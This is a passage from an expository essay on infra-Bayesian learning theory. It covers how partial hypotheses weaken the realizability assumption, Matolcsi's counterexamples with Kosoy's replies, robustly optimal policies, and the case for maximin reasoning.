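
For a coin, one such set gives the next toss a probability of heads between k/(n + 2) and (k + 2)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses. This interval runs from 0 to 1 before the first toss, and from 0.49 to 0.51 after 49 heads in 98 tosses. It narrows only because every distribution in the set treats the tosses as independent, with a fixed bias. The agent's ability to learn therefore depends on an assumption about the coin that may be false.

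### Two arms and three true hypotheses

Many true hypotheses lie between the vacuous hypothesis and a complete description of the world, and the most useful one in the agent's class determines its guarantee. Suppose an agent chooses between two arms that give 1 point or nothing. Arm B gives the point with probability 0.5 in every round. Arm A's probability varies from round to round between 0.55 and 0.75, so A is always the better arm. The following hypotheses are all true.

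| Hypothesis | Worst case for A | Worst case for B | Maximin choice | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous: anything can happen | 0 | 0 | either arm | 0 |
| Loose: A pays at least 0.4 on average, B pays 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | B | 0.5 |
| Tight: A pays at least 0.55 on average, B pays 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | A | 0.55 |

An agent with only the vacuous and loose hypotheses can pull B forever and have no regret in the infra-Bayesian sense. If A's mean is 0.65 over the long run, this agent loses 0.15 points a round by never pulling A. Once the hypothesis class also contains the tight hypothesis, pulling B forever has a regret of 0.05 a round, so any learner with low regret has to learn to pull A.

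Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that behaves this way in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In one experiment, an unknown mechanism sets new reward probabilities every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent's only hypothesis is that the probabilities lie in these ranges. It always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, and it would not switch even if arm 1 kept giving more reward.

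Aryal and colleagues defend this behaviour as correct, because an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent switches. However, a learner that usually picks the arm with the best average so far, but occasionally explores, would also get at least about 0.4 in the long run, and more if arm 1 stayed better. The agent never switches because it has only one hypothesis, and no observation can change which arm is best under that hypothesis. In the experiment, its worst-case regret was lower than the Bayesian agents', but each of those agents was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would also have chosen arm 2.

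When there are only two arms, an agent doesn't need good hypotheses, because it can try both and compare the averages. The example matters because it is a small model of problems with too many options to try.

A designer can also avoid guessing the right numbers by including every hypothesis of the form "A pays at least a and B pays at least b", with a and b in steps of 0.01. That makes about 10,000 hypotheses, most of them false. A false hypothesis such as "B pays at least 0.8" makes the agent waste some pulls on B before the average shows that B pays less. Going from 3 hypotheses to 10,000 raises Appel and Kosoy's bound on estimation error only from about 6 to about 15, again with δ = 0.01. The designer therefore has to know what kind of regularity to look for, but not its exact size. This weakens the two-arm example considerably, though a grid of fixed lower limits would still miss a pattern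 such as "A pays well after rain".

### When every useful hypothesis is slightly false

Suppose the class contains only the vacuous and tight hypotheses, and A's probability of giving a reward dips to 0.54 in a single round. The tight hypothesis is now false, because a hypothesis is true only if the environment's probabilities stay within its credal sets after every history. Only the vacuous hypothesis remains true, so the guaranteed average reward falls from 0.55 to 0. Yet the dip lowers the expected total reward of an agent that pulls A by only 0.01.

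A short argument recovers most of the guarantee in this case. Imagine a second environment in which A pays with probability 0.55 in the bad round and which otherwise matches the true one. The tight hypothesis is true there, so the regret bound applies. If both environments use the same random draws, their outcomes in the bad round differ with a probability of only 0.01. With a probability of at least 0.99, the agent sees and does exactly the same things in both, so its average reward in the true environment is at most 0.01 lower. More generally, let ε_t be the most by which the environment can violate the hypothesis in round t, measured as the largest change in the probability of any event. Then

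average reward ≥ V* − R_T/T − (ε_1 + … + ε_T).

This bound is useful as long as violations are rare and small. But if A paid 0.54 in every round, the violations would add up to 0.55 after 55 rounds, and the bound would guarantee nothing.

Low regret alone can't guarantee much more than this. Suppose we add a third arm, C, which always gives a reward of 0, and consider a learner that plays two million rounds. It pulls A for the first million, then stays with A if A's average is at least 0.545 and switches to C otherwise. If the tight hypothesis is true, the probability that the learner switches to C is below 10^−21, so its regret is practically zero. If A instead gives 0.54 in every round, the hypothesis is off by only 0.01, but the learner almost certainly switches to C and averages 0.27, half of what it would have averaged by staying with A. Nobody would design such a learner, but a theorem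 about all low-regret learners has to cover it, as Matolcsi's test cases also show. A stronger guarantee would have to come from the details of a particular algorithm.

Parts of such a result already exist. For robust bandits with linear constraints, Kosoy and Pathak prove that an arm's reward falls below its worst-case value by at most a constant times the distance between the outcome and the true constraints. So an arm whose average outcome violates a constraint only slightly is still nearly as good as the hypothesis implies, unless the constant is very large. They use this lemma to handle errors in the learner's estimate of a true hypothesis. Extending it to a class of slightly false hypotheses would also require showing that the learner keeps using the nearly true one. Kosoy's algorithm IUCB permanently discards any hypothesis that the data appear to contradict, and has no rule for when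 none is left. The main theorems of these papers, and those of Appel and Kosoy, don't cover a class without a true hypothesis.

Theorists have proved bounds of the missing kind for ordinary hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy describe earlier work in which the regret bound has an extra term proportional to T and to the distance between the environment and the class. Under such a bound, a hypothesis that is off by 0.01 in every round would add at most a fixed multiple of 0.01 to the agent's regret per round. Most of this work covers only learners that estimate how good their actions are without modelling the environment. It also typically requires an approximation that is good in every state, but realistic approximations are often good only in particular regions.

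Another remedy is to widen partial hypotheses in advance. If the designer replaces "A pays at least 0.55" with "A pays at least 0.54", the hypothesis stays true during the dip and the guarantee falls only to 0.54. Appel and Kosoy use this idea in one of their proofs to handle an infinite class of hypotheses. They choose finitely many closely spaced hypotheses and "fatten" each one by adding every distribution within a small distance of its credal sets. A true hypothesis that lies between the chosen ones then fits inside a fattened one. A Bayesian can't do the same with complete hypotheses, because widening a single distribution turns it into a set.

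Widening works only if the designer knows how large an error to allow, and it makes the agent too cautious if the errors are large but rare. If A's probability fell to 0.3 in one round out of a million, a hypothesis with a fixed lower limit would have to set it at 0.3, and the agent would then prefer B.

An agent might instead add new hypotheses when its class turns out to be wrong. Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed an "open-minded" Bayesianism in which the learner can adopt new statistical hypotheses. A chapter by de Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, shows that their scheme loses the classical guarantee that the learner's beliefs almost surely merge with the true hypothesis, and proposes a forward-looking version in response. The infra-Bayesian regret theorems assume a class fixed at the start.

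### Why a true partial hypothesis is easier to have

Supporters of infra-Bayesianism can accept all this and still say that the theory has made progress. On AXRP, Kosoy described it as "meant to deal with" non-realizability, but the claims in the technical papers are more modest. Appel and Kosoy say that the realizability assumption becomes "much weaker and more realistic". Kosoy's thesis describes the approach as "making do with a weaker assumption" and says that the resulting notion of regret is also weaker.

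One reason to think the new assumption is much weaker is that a single partial hypothesis can cover many environments. Take a sequence of 200 bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The other 100 bits have about 10^30 possible combinations. A class of complete, deterministic hypotheses would need one member for each combination, while the partial hypothesis "the even bits are 0" covers them all.

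The designer can also make a hypothesis less precise to reduce the risk that it is false. Widening a true hypothesis never makes it false, so a designer who doubts that A always yields at least 0.55 can lower the bound to 0.5 or 0.4. A designer who doubts a complete hypothesis can only replace it with another exact description, which may be just as wrong.

Besides the household robot, Appel and Kosoy give two more examples where this flexibility should help. A self-driving car can predict other cars partly from physics and common driving habits, but not from the quirks of each driver. Unknown objects also keep entering the range of its sensors, at rates that can vary in complicated ways between days and districts. An AI system that manages a share portfolio faces a harder problem because some traders may learn from its past behaviour and try to profit at its expense. A complete hypothesis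 would have to describe how those traders learn, while a partial one can leave their behaviour open and still constrain whatever the system does understand. Neither example comes with a hypothesis that is true of roads or markets, so the examples make the claim plausible but don't test it.

Like the courier, the agent doesn't have to know which of its hypotheses are true. A designer can therefore include many speculative hypotheses, and the agent can benefit from any that are true. But the whole class still has to be learnable, and the agent has to be able to compute with it.

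In a comment on *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Kosoy called it "a natural assumption" that some prior is both rich enough to be useful and simple enough to compute with. Her first reason was that a version of Solomonoff's prior with limits on computation almost has both properties, and fails only because some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Her second was that simple algorithms can do well in many domains, as they do in deep learning, and she thinks such a prior probably explains this mathematically. She also suggested that an agent could consider more hypotheses by representing them symbolically, as people seem to do.

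The success of deep learning is evidence that the world contains regularities that simple methods can find. It is weaker evidence that some hypothesis holds in every round, as the theorems require. A neural network can be very useful while being slightly wrong nearly all the time. Kosoy's reply also treats the existence of a suitable prior as an assumption, which is the critics' point.

### Removed, weakened or merely renamed

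People who disagree about whether infra-Bayesianism solves non-realizability may have different claims in mind.

The boldest claim for infra-Bayesianism, that it removes the realizability assumption, is true only of the empty guarantee that comes with the vacuous hypothesis. If some environment gives a reward of 0 whatever the agent does, no agent can guarantee an average reward above 0 in every environment. Any theory with a stronger guarantee has to exclude some environments, so it would be unfair to hold this against infra-Bayesianism in particular.

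The new assumption holds in some cases where the old one fails, so the most dismissive claim, that the theory merely renames the assumption, is wrong. For example, a class with only two complete hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3, excludes a fair coin, but the partial hypothesis "the probability of heads is between 1/3 and 2/3" includes it. Similarly, if the even-numbered bits of a sequence are all 0 and an uncomputable rule produces the odd-numbered bits, no computable hypothesis describes the whole sequence with certainty, but the partial hypothesis "the even bits are 0" is still true.

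Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption, because every complete hypothesis is also a partial hypothesis whose credal sets each contain one distribution. A designer can therefore start from any class of complete hypotheses and widen them to cover more environments, while still covering all the original ones. This doesn't make every class of partial hypotheses better than every class of complete ones. For example, two partial hypotheses that put the probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.7 exclude a fair coin, which the single complete hypothesis "heads has probability 1/2" describes exactly.

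Logic doesn't determine how much the designer gains by widening a hypothesis, because each widening can also lower the guarantee. In the two-arm example, the guarantee falls from 0.55 under the tight hypothesis to 0.5 under the loose one and 0 under the vacuous one. Whether an agent can have a hypothesis wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful depends on the regularities in its environment and on which of them the agent can represent.

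## How detailed the partial hypotheses must be

A true partial hypothesis can still be too vague to keep an agent from an obvious mistake. In February 2023, David Matolcsi used the examples in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* to examine how much detail is enough. Most of the examples put a classical learner and then an infra-Bayesian one in an environment that no hypothesis in the class fully describes. Kosoy replied in the comments, and the two then debated whether an agent should ever touch a hot stove.

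The examples count losses instead of rewards, so the agent wants a low total and Murphy wants a high one. In each round, the agent chooses between two actions, X and Y, and Y's loss is 1 point higher than X's. The agent then sees a bit, which the environment produces regardless of what the agent does. The agent should therefore always play X.

### A pattern that every hypothesis makes improbable

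Suppose first that the bits themselves add no loss. The classical learner's hypothesis class consists of ordinary bandits, in which the probability of a 1 depends only on the current action. The learner plays Y as long as the bits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and switches permanently to X as soon as they stop.

If the bits are fair coin tosses, the alternation continues each round with probability 1/2, so the learner plays Y an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 times. No other bandit raises this average above about 2.2. The policy's regret over a million rounds is therefore about two points, and by the usual standard the learner has learned the class. But in an environment where the bits always alternate, the policy plays Y forever. Matolcsi adds that the same problem arises when the alternation is slightly noisy, because the policy can tolerate some exceptions before it switches to X,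 and even a roughly alternating sequence is very unlikely to last under any bandit.

An infra-Bayesian learner can avoid this mistake with only the vacuous hypothesis, under which Murphy can show any bits. Always playing X still loses no points, but Murphy could make the peculiar policy lose 1 point a round by alternating the bits. A learner with low regret under the vacuous hypothesis therefore can't have this flaw or any other that makes it keep playing Y after some sequence of bits.

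This protection disappears once the bits matter. In Matolcsi's infra-Bayesian version, the agent loses another 10 points whenever the bit is a 1. Let each hypothesis put the probability of a 1 in some interval, the same for both actions. There are two kinds of interval to check:

- If the upper end is 0.99 or less, Murphy can't keep the alternation going for long, because each 1 in the pattern has at least a 1% chance of failing to appear. The learner plays Y at most about 200 times on average, however long it lives.
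- If the upper end is above 0.99, Murphy can keep the alternation going for longer but has no reason to. Alternating bits cost the learner 5 points a round for the 1s and 1 point for playing Y. Showing a 1 as often as the hypothesis allows costs it at least 9.9.

The peculiar policy therefore has low regret under every hypothesis in the class, including the vacuous one, and the learner again plays Y forever in the alternating environment.

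Matolcsi applies the argument to robust bandits in general, but it requires the interval to be the same for both actions. Suppose the class also contained a hypothesis that capped the probability of a 1 at 0.1 after X and didn't restrict it after Y. Under this hypothesis, always playing X would lose at most 1 point a round on average, while Murphy could use alternating bits to keep the peculiar learner on Y and make it lose 6. A learner with low regret under this hypothesis therefore can't follow the peculiar policy. Including a hypothesis can thus protect an agent even where the hypothesis is false, as this one is in the alternating environment.

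Without it, the flaw survives because the only true hypothesis guarantees so little. The vacuous hypothesis promises an average loss of at most 10, and an agent that always plays X in the alternating environment loses only 5. The learner can waste the difference without violating its regret bound. Write L* for the best worst-case average loss under the true hypothesis, L for the average loss in the actual environment of an agent that makes no avoidable mistakes, and w for the average loss that avoidable mistakes add. The regret bound requires L + w ≤ L* + R_T/T, so

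w ≤ (L* − L) + R_T/T.

The difference L* − L is the slack in the guarantee. A regret bound under a true hypothesis rules out a mistake that loses w points every round only if the slack is smaller than w.

### The square-free numbers

A richer class can include the alternating pattern, since a model with a few hidden states can produce it. Matolcsi's next example uses a pattern that no finite-state model produces. A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so 10 is square-free but 12, which is divisible by 4, is not. The environment shows a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 everywhere else. The learner's flaw is that it plays Y as long as the bits follow this pattern.

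A classical learner whose class consists of finite-state models can have this flaw, because each model gives the sequence a probability that shrinks toward zero. Adding a model that captures part of the rule doesn't help. Suppose the model predicts 0 at every multiple of 4 or 9 and gives each other bit a probability of 1/2 of being 0 or 1. The first 300 rounds include 200 of these other bits, so the model gives the square-free sequence a probability of one in 2^200. A flaw that appears only on that sequence therefore adds almost nothing to the learner's expected loss.

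The partial hypothesis "every bit at a multiple of 4 or 9 is 0" leaves the other bits to Murphy, who can produce the square-free sequence for certain. The share of square-free numbers among all whole numbers is 6/π², about 0.608, so a learner with the flaw loses 6.08 points a round to the 1s in the sequence, and playing Y raises the loss to 7.08. Murphy could instead show a 1 wherever the hypothesis allows it. Multiples of 4 or 9 make up 1/4 + 1/9 − 1/36 = 1/3 of all positions, so the learner would lose 6.67 points a round to 1s in the remaining two-thirds. Since Murphy can inflict a larger loss by exploiting the flaw, a learner with the flaw would have a regret of about 0.41 points a round under this hypothesis, so a learner with low regret can't have it.

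The result depends heavily on how much of the pattern the hypothesis covers.

| Positions that must hold a 0 | Share left open | Worst-case loss when playing X | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vacuous) | 1 | 10 | 3.92 |
| Multiples of 9 | 0.889 | 8.89 | 2.81 |
| Multiples of 4 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 1.42 |
| Multiples of 4 or 9 | 0.667 | 6.67 | 0.59 |
| Multiples of 4, 9 or 25 | 0.64 | 6.4 | 0.32 |
| Multiples of 4, 9, 25 or 49 | 0.627 | 6.27 | 0.19 |

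Playing Y loses 1 point, so neither the hypothesis about multiples of 4 nor the one about multiples of 9 is precise enough on its own. Including both separately in the class is still not enough, because the regret bound applies to each true hypothesis by itself, and a learner with the flaw loses less than either hypothesis allows. The class has to contain the combined hypothesis. An agent that has noticed many separate regularities therefore gets the benefit of them together only if its class also includes their combinations.

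The smaller the loss from a mistake, the more detail the hypothesis needs. If Y lost 0.5 points more than X, the hypothesis would also need to cover the multiples of 25. If Y lost 0.1 points more, it would need to cover the multiples of the squares of all the primes up to 17. A finite-state model that tracks its position in the repeating cycle needs 36 positions for the multiples of 4 and 9, and about 260 billion for the multiples of the squares of the primes up to 17. A short program could express the same rule without listing the positions, which fits Kosoy's suggestion that agents should represent some hypotheses symbolically.

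Matolcsi calls the original result an improvement on classical theory, and the table supports this by showing that a simple hypothesis that describes a third of the bits protects the agent on a sequence its class can't describe in full. He thinks the main hope for infra-Bayesian learning is a class that is small enough for the agent to represent but still contains, for every environment the agent might meet, a hypothesis that approximates it closely enough to exclude such flaws. He leaves open whether such a class exists. He also finds the flaws contrived, since it is hard to see why anyone would end up with a learner that fails on exactly this sequence. But the sequence itself follows a simple rule, so an environment could easily produce it even though every hypothesis in the class makes it improbable.

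### Messages in Morse code

Low regret is a weak requirement. A Bayes-optimal agent, which minimizes its expected loss under a prior, has fewer flaws. If it is certain that its actions don't influence the bits, and it gives every finite sequence of bits positive probability, it never plays Y, because replacing Y with X after any history would lower its expected loss. This argument no longer works if the agent's hypothesis class also includes environments that react to its actions, because the reaction to Y might make up for Y's extra loss.

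Matolcsi's example has the same losses as before, 1 for playing Y and 10 whenever the bit is 1. The agent experiments for a while and finds no connection between its actions and the bits. Then it notices that the bits spell out a message in Morse code. The message promises that if the agent plays Y until round 1,000, the next 1,000 bits will be 0s. The agent complies, but the 0s don't come. A new message apologizes and makes the same offer for round 10,000, and so on.

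A classical agent falls for this if its prior gives a lot of weight to environments that send such messages and keep their promises, and very little to any other environment that would send them. Each new message then makes an honest sender look likely again. How long the agent keeps complying depends on how it values the future. Matolcsi uses a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that a loss t rounds from now counts γ^t times as much as a loss today, and the agent in effect plans about 1/(1 − γ) rounds ahead. Suppose that at round t the agent thinks the promise has a 1/2 chance of being true, and that paying 1 point now would save it 10 points at round 10t. It complies as long as

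γ^(9t) × 10 × 1/2 > 1,

which holds until t reaches about 0.18/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9999, that is about round 1,800. These rounds carry about 16% of the total weight of the agent's discounted future, however close γ is to 1, so the deception costs it an average of about 0.16 points a round. None of its hypotheses involves a trap, because every promised effect is over after a fixed number of rounds. The class can be learnable. The trouble is that the lying environment isn't in it.

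An infra-Bayes-optimal agent minimizes the prior-weighted average of the worst-case losses under its partial hypotheses. Suppose some of these hypotheses require Murphy to send the messages and keep the promises, and the others don't require messages. Under the others, a Murphy with enough control to spell out messages would show 1s instead. Messages therefore never appear in their worst cases, and the agent's response to a message doesn't affect those losses. That response depends only on the hypotheses with honest messages, which favour Y.

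Matolcsi thinks the two versions are very similar. A prior that favours simple hypotheses might remove the problem in both, as a known theorem about Solomonoff induction suggests for pure prediction.

The slack formula implies another way to protect the infra-Bayesian agent. If the agent's hypothesis class is learnable, its average regret goes to zero under every hypothesis with positive prior weight, so one true hypothesis with a slack below 0.16 would protect a sufficiently patient agent. That hypothesis could leave the wording of the messages open, as long as it bounded the share of 1s closely enough. A classical agent would need a hypothesis that also assigned probabilities to the words.

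### The hot stove

In Matolcsi's best-known example, an agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and has no hypotheses about anything else. Rain and a stubbed toe are what it expects from Murphy. When the rain stops, the agent suspects a trick to lure it to the stove and stays away. Then it finds a coin. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to the agent than an unburned hand, so Murphy would not have allowed both just to burn it. None of the agent's hypotheses accounts for such luck, so it no longer has a reason to avoid the stove.

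The arithmetic is the same as in the example with the bits. Suppose a burn adds 1 point of loss and everything else in a day adds between 0 and 10. The true hypothesis "the stove burns, and anything else can happen" guarantees an average daily loss of at most 10. If the rest of an ordinary day adds 4, the slack is 6. The agent could burn its hand every day, lose 5 points a day, and still do much better than the guarantee. If the rest of every day added 10, there would be no slack, and the agent would have to avoid the stove to meet the guarantee. Unrelated events therefore determine whether an agent with low regret has to act on something it has already learned.

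Matolcsi concedes that the story is somewhat unfair. The agent has this problem only if enough good things happen that none of its hypotheses explains. If a hypothesis explains most of its good luck, the agent can attribute the rest to an attempt to trick it, and it keeps away from the stove. But it is unclear what class of hypotheses could explain every good event closely enough.

The most promising repair he had heard of was a family of hypotheses, each saying "the stove always burns, and everything else gives an average loss of at most c", for many values of c. If those values were 0.5 apart, the smallest true c would exceed the real average loss by less than 0.5. A burn adds a loss of 1, so the slack would be too small to allow a burn a day. The agent could also do this without understanding the weather.

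The words "on average" cause the difficulty. A hypothesis could set a limit for every window of fixed length, such as at least 35 good days in every 100. But suppose good and bad days alternate in runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 days and so on, and the agent loses 10 points on each bad day and none on a good day. A window of any fixed length will eventually fall entirely within a bad run. The only hypotheses of this kind that remain true are those that allow every day in a window to be bad, although only about half of all days are bad.

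A hypothesis could instead limit the discounted loss over the agent's whole life, but then it would have to depend on γ. Learnability means that average regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1 while the hypotheses stay the same, and hypotheses that change with γ can make this impossible. Matolcsi's example is a stove that burns the agent 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and then turns things to gold. With γ = 0.9999, the agent would have to burn its hand 5,000 times, for about half its effective lifetime, to test this hypothesis. The test is a disaster if the hypothesis is false, but an agent that skips it misses a fortune if the hypothesis is true. A hypothesis with a fixed number of burns, such as 10,000, avoids this problem because the loss from testing it becomes negligible as γ approaches 1.

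The stove of gold shows that a class can't include arbitrary hypotheses that mention γ, but it doesn't show that a simple limit on the discounted loss would do harm. Matolcsi saw no third way to define the average, but one candidate is the running average since the first day, which a hypothesis could limit from some fixed day onward. With the doubling runs, the share of bad days so far swings between about 1/3 and 2/3, so the limit would have to be about 6.7 points, while a patient agent's discounted average loss is about 5. The slack of 1.7 points would rule out a daily burn that loses 2 points, but not one that loses 1. Limiting the running average therefore works for environments with stable averages and only partly for this one. Such a hypothesis also needs a counter that can grow forever, so the learnability theorem for finite-state hypotheses doesn't cover it.

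### Exploration and optimistic algorithms

Kosoy replied that the story misinterprets the agent's behaviour, because the agent touches the stove to explore, not to celebrate. It is testing hypotheses under which touching the stove is sometimes good, and any agent has to explore to learn. She wrote that early chemists may have looked just as foolish to their neighbours, but their experiments led to fertilizers, medicines and plastics.

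Matolcsi answered that the agent in the story has finished exploring and has burned its hand often enough that it would normally stay away. He granted that the problem might be unavoidable but found it weird that a change in the weather could cancel the guarantee. He has a point about exploration, which takes up a vanishing share of an agent's rounds in a learnable class, whereas the regret bound allows the lucky agent to burn its hand every day.

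Kosoy agreed that the bound doesn't rule this out and turned to the algorithms that achieve such bounds. A natural one works optimistically. It occasionally picks a hypothesis that is plausible given the observations so far and follows the best policy for it. It has no reason to touch the stove unless some plausible hypothesis makes touching it worthwhile.

A later algorithm by Kosoy and Pathak lets us check this reply in a simple setting, the robust bandit with linear constraints. The learner keeps a guess, too narrow at first, about which average outcomes each arm can produce. If the guess allows no outcome for some arm, the learner picks that arm. Otherwise it picks the arm with the best worst case under the guess. It plays the chosen arm for a block of rounds, and if the average outcome falls outside the guess, it widens the guess to include that outcome.

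If touching the stove is one of the arms, later sunshine or money cannot raise the learner's estimate for it, because widening the guess can only lower an arm's worst case. The learner goes back to the stove only if its estimates for all the other arms fall at least as low, which is the kind of reason Kosoy had in mind. The first test may still be painful, because the blocks that give this version its best regret bound are about T^(2/3) rounds long, or 10,000 rounds when T is a million.

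This supports Kosoy's reply for bandits, where the learner chooses a single arm and the best arm under a hypothesis doesn't depend on earlier outcomes. But when a policy extends over time, an optimal policy for a plausible hypothesis can be foolish. Under "the stove burns, and anything else can happen", one optimal policy is never to touch the stove, and another is to touch it only after a very lucky day. Both have the same worst case, because Murphy never allows a lucky day. An optimistic algorithm that followed the second policy would get burned whenever a lucky day did come. Kosoy therefore added the condition that the algorithm must follow a reasonable policy.

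### Robustly optimal policies

The same problem arises in game theory, where a Nash equilibrium may prescribe arbitrary behaviour after histories that have probability zero (Ganzfried, 2026, *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*). It also arises in planning against a known environment, since a policy that is optimal from a given starting point need not act well in states it never visits (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

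The usual remedy in game theory is to assume that players sometimes make mistakes. In one of Ganzfried's examples, a player can stay out and receive 1, or go in and then choose between G, which gives 1, and B, which gives 0. The plan "stay out, but choose B if I am inside" gives 1, the most any plan can give. But if the player goes in by mistake with some small probability, this plan gives less than "stay out, but choose G if I am inside". Only the second plan remains optimal as the probability of a mistake shrinks to zero.

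Kosoy extended this to partial hypotheses. She called a policy robustly optimal if it is the limit of policies that are optimal for the same hypothesis with a little noise added. Noise makes lucky days happen occasionally, even when Murphy would never allow them, so a policy of touching the stove after a lucky day does worse and is not robustly optimal. Kosoy then proposed requiring a learning algorithm to converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true hypothesis, or for hypotheses that approach it. This requirement is strictly stronger than a regret bound. She conjectured that the robust version of the Bayes-optimal policy would satisfy it whenever any policy could.

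Her definition doesn't specify where the noise goes, and the placement can matter. Ganzfried's player would also get 1 by going in and choosing G. Players who allow for their own later mistakes should stay out, since they might choose B by accident after going in, while players who ignore those mistakes can do either.

Kosoy withdrew the requirement in a follow-up comment. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and usually no policy is optimal for all of them. In the earlier two-arm example, both hypotheses are true, but B is optimal under the loose one and A under the tight one, so a learner can't converge to both policies.

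She then considered a weaker requirement, that for every true hypothesis the algorithm converge to a robustly optimal policy for some refinement (a narrower version) of it. This doesn't guarantee low regret, so the algorithm would also have to meet a regret bound. The requirement is also still too permissive. Suppose observation p and action a carry no loss, while observation q carries a loss of 1 and action b a loss of 0.1. Under the vacuous hypothesis, the only robustly optimal policy is always to take a. The policy "take a, but take b after seeing p" looks foolish, and adding noise shows that it is. But it is robustly optimal under a refinement of the vacuous hypothesis in which, after p, taking b brings p again and taking a brings q, because it accepts a loss of 0.1 to avoid a loss of 1.

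Research on robust planning has a simpler way to discard foolish policies. Grand-Clément shows that a policy with the best worst case can be Pareto dominated, meaning that another policy does at least as well in every possible environment and better in at least one. In his example, the agent faces one of two environments, and the best achievable worst-case return is 1. One policy earns 1 in both environments, and another earns 1 in the first and 2 in the second. A pure worst-case rule ranks them equally. An agent that breaks the tie by adding returns across the environments chooses the undominated policy. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) reports that a similar refinement can significantly improve results outside the worst case when planners decide where to build facilities.

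This remedy fails on Kosoy's example for the same reason that hers does. The vacuous hypothesis allows an environment in which b brings good luck, and the foolish policy does better there than always taking a, so it is not dominated. Likewise, "the stove burns, and anything else can happen" allows a world in which people get a reward for burning their hands. An agent can discard the foolish policy only if it knows that what it does with the stove doesn't affect the rest of the world.

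Kosoy considered a hypothesis of this kind, in which the observations can be anything but don't depend on the agent's actions. Always taking a is then the only robustly optimal policy, and it remains so under every refinement. The usual finite-state form can't express this hypothesis, though, because it gives Murphy a separate choice for every state and action. Kosoy would have to limit what Murphy can see, and she was unsure whether the requirement would then be consistent. Limiting Murphy's information isn't enough by itself, because Grand-Clément's results show that if the adversary has a separate set of options for each state and action, it makes no difference whether it chooses before or after seeing the state and action. The hypothesis also has to link what would happen under different actions.

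The later regret theorems have the same slack, because Appel and Kosoy, like Kosoy and Pathak, bound only regret. Under these guarantees, a class has to contain a true hypothesis that accounts for nearly all of the agent's good luck, to within the loss from the mistake it is meant to prevent. Such a hypothesis needs much less detail than a full description of the world, but much more than the single fact that the stove burns. With a requirement like robust optimality, a cruder hypothesis might be enough, provided it ruled out hidden connections between the stove and everything else.

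Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never really learn that the stove always burns. A rich enough prior always includes some hypothesis in which touching it helps, and only an agent with a perfect model of its environment could rule this out. This is a good defence of rare tests, but not of a burn after every stroke of luck. A designer also can't solve the problem just by adding hypotheses. A larger class is more likely to contain one that explains the agent's luck, but it will also contain more that give the agent a reason to touch the stove again.

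## Whether worst-case reasoning makes the agent too pessimistic

The agent at the stove expected rain and a stubbed toe because it had no hypothesis about either. This looks like a strange way to treat ignorance, since not knowing how the weather works is no reason to expect the worst weather. Somebody who planned every day around the worst that could happen would also get very little done. One early critic pointed out that in the worst case a person has a stroke within the next few seconds, yet nobody chooses plans by how well they would turn out in that case.

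Maximin compares worst-case expected rewards, not worst outcomes, so part of the objection rests on a misreading. Suppose crossing a road earns 1 point, an accident loses 10,000 points, and the agent's hypothesis limits the probability of an accident to one in a million. Even in the worst case, the risk lowers the expected reward of crossing by 0.01, so the agent crosses.

Kosoy's main reply is that the agent has a prior over many partial hypotheses and applies maximin only within each of them. One hypothesis can put a low upper limit on the probability of a stroke. The agent will learn that this hypothesis fits and plan accordingly. In her words, the agent assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable".

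If the agent gives the hypotheses the weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the value of a policy π is

w₁ · V₁(π) + w₂ · V₂(π) + …,

where each V is the lowest expected reward that the policy can have under that hypothesis. Suppose a meteor may hit the agent's town tomorrow. Going to work is worth 10 points if there is no meteor and nothing if there is, while staying at home to say goodbye to the family is worth 2 points in either case. An agent that gives 95% to "no meteor" and 5% to "there may be a meteor" values work at 9.5 and goodbyes at 2, so it goes to work. It would stay at home only if the meteor hypothesis had a weight above 80%. But an agent with a single partial hypothesis that allows both possibilities, without any probabilities, values work at 0 and spends every day saying goodbye.

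Diffractor adds that a hypothesis under which every policy does equally badly does not affect which policy the agent chooses, because it contributes the same amount to the value of each. An agent can therefore give some weight to the vacuous hypothesis without becoming paralysed, as long as it also has hypotheses under which its choices matter.

The agent still refuses some bets that a Bayesian would take. Suppose it suspects that a stranger who is choosing bits slightly prefers 1s, and puts the probability of a 1 between 0.45 and 0.65. At even odds, a $1 bet has a worst-case expected loss of 10 cents on 1 and 30 cents on 0, so the agent refuses both. A Bayesian who thought the probability was 0.55 would bet on 1. Diffractor again answers by adding hypotheses. If the agent also considers that the stranger may be more predictable than this, it can bet occasionally and stop if it keeps losing.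 It then loses little if the bits are unpredictable, and earns money if they aren't.

### Axioms for maximin

Kosoy defends maximin because it guarantees the agent a minimum reward, which planning for the best case would not. Economists defend it by starting from people's preferences. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B also contains 100 black and red balls, but the subject doesn't know how many of each. People are typically indifferent between betting on black and red within each urn, but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No probability distribution fits these preferences, because black and red from urn B would both need a probability below one half.

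Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people know too little about urn B to form a single prior. They consider a set of priors and value each bet by its lowest expected utility. The formal theory concerns "acts", each of which gives a lottery over prizes in every possible state of the world. It has six axioms:

- The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of them is worse.
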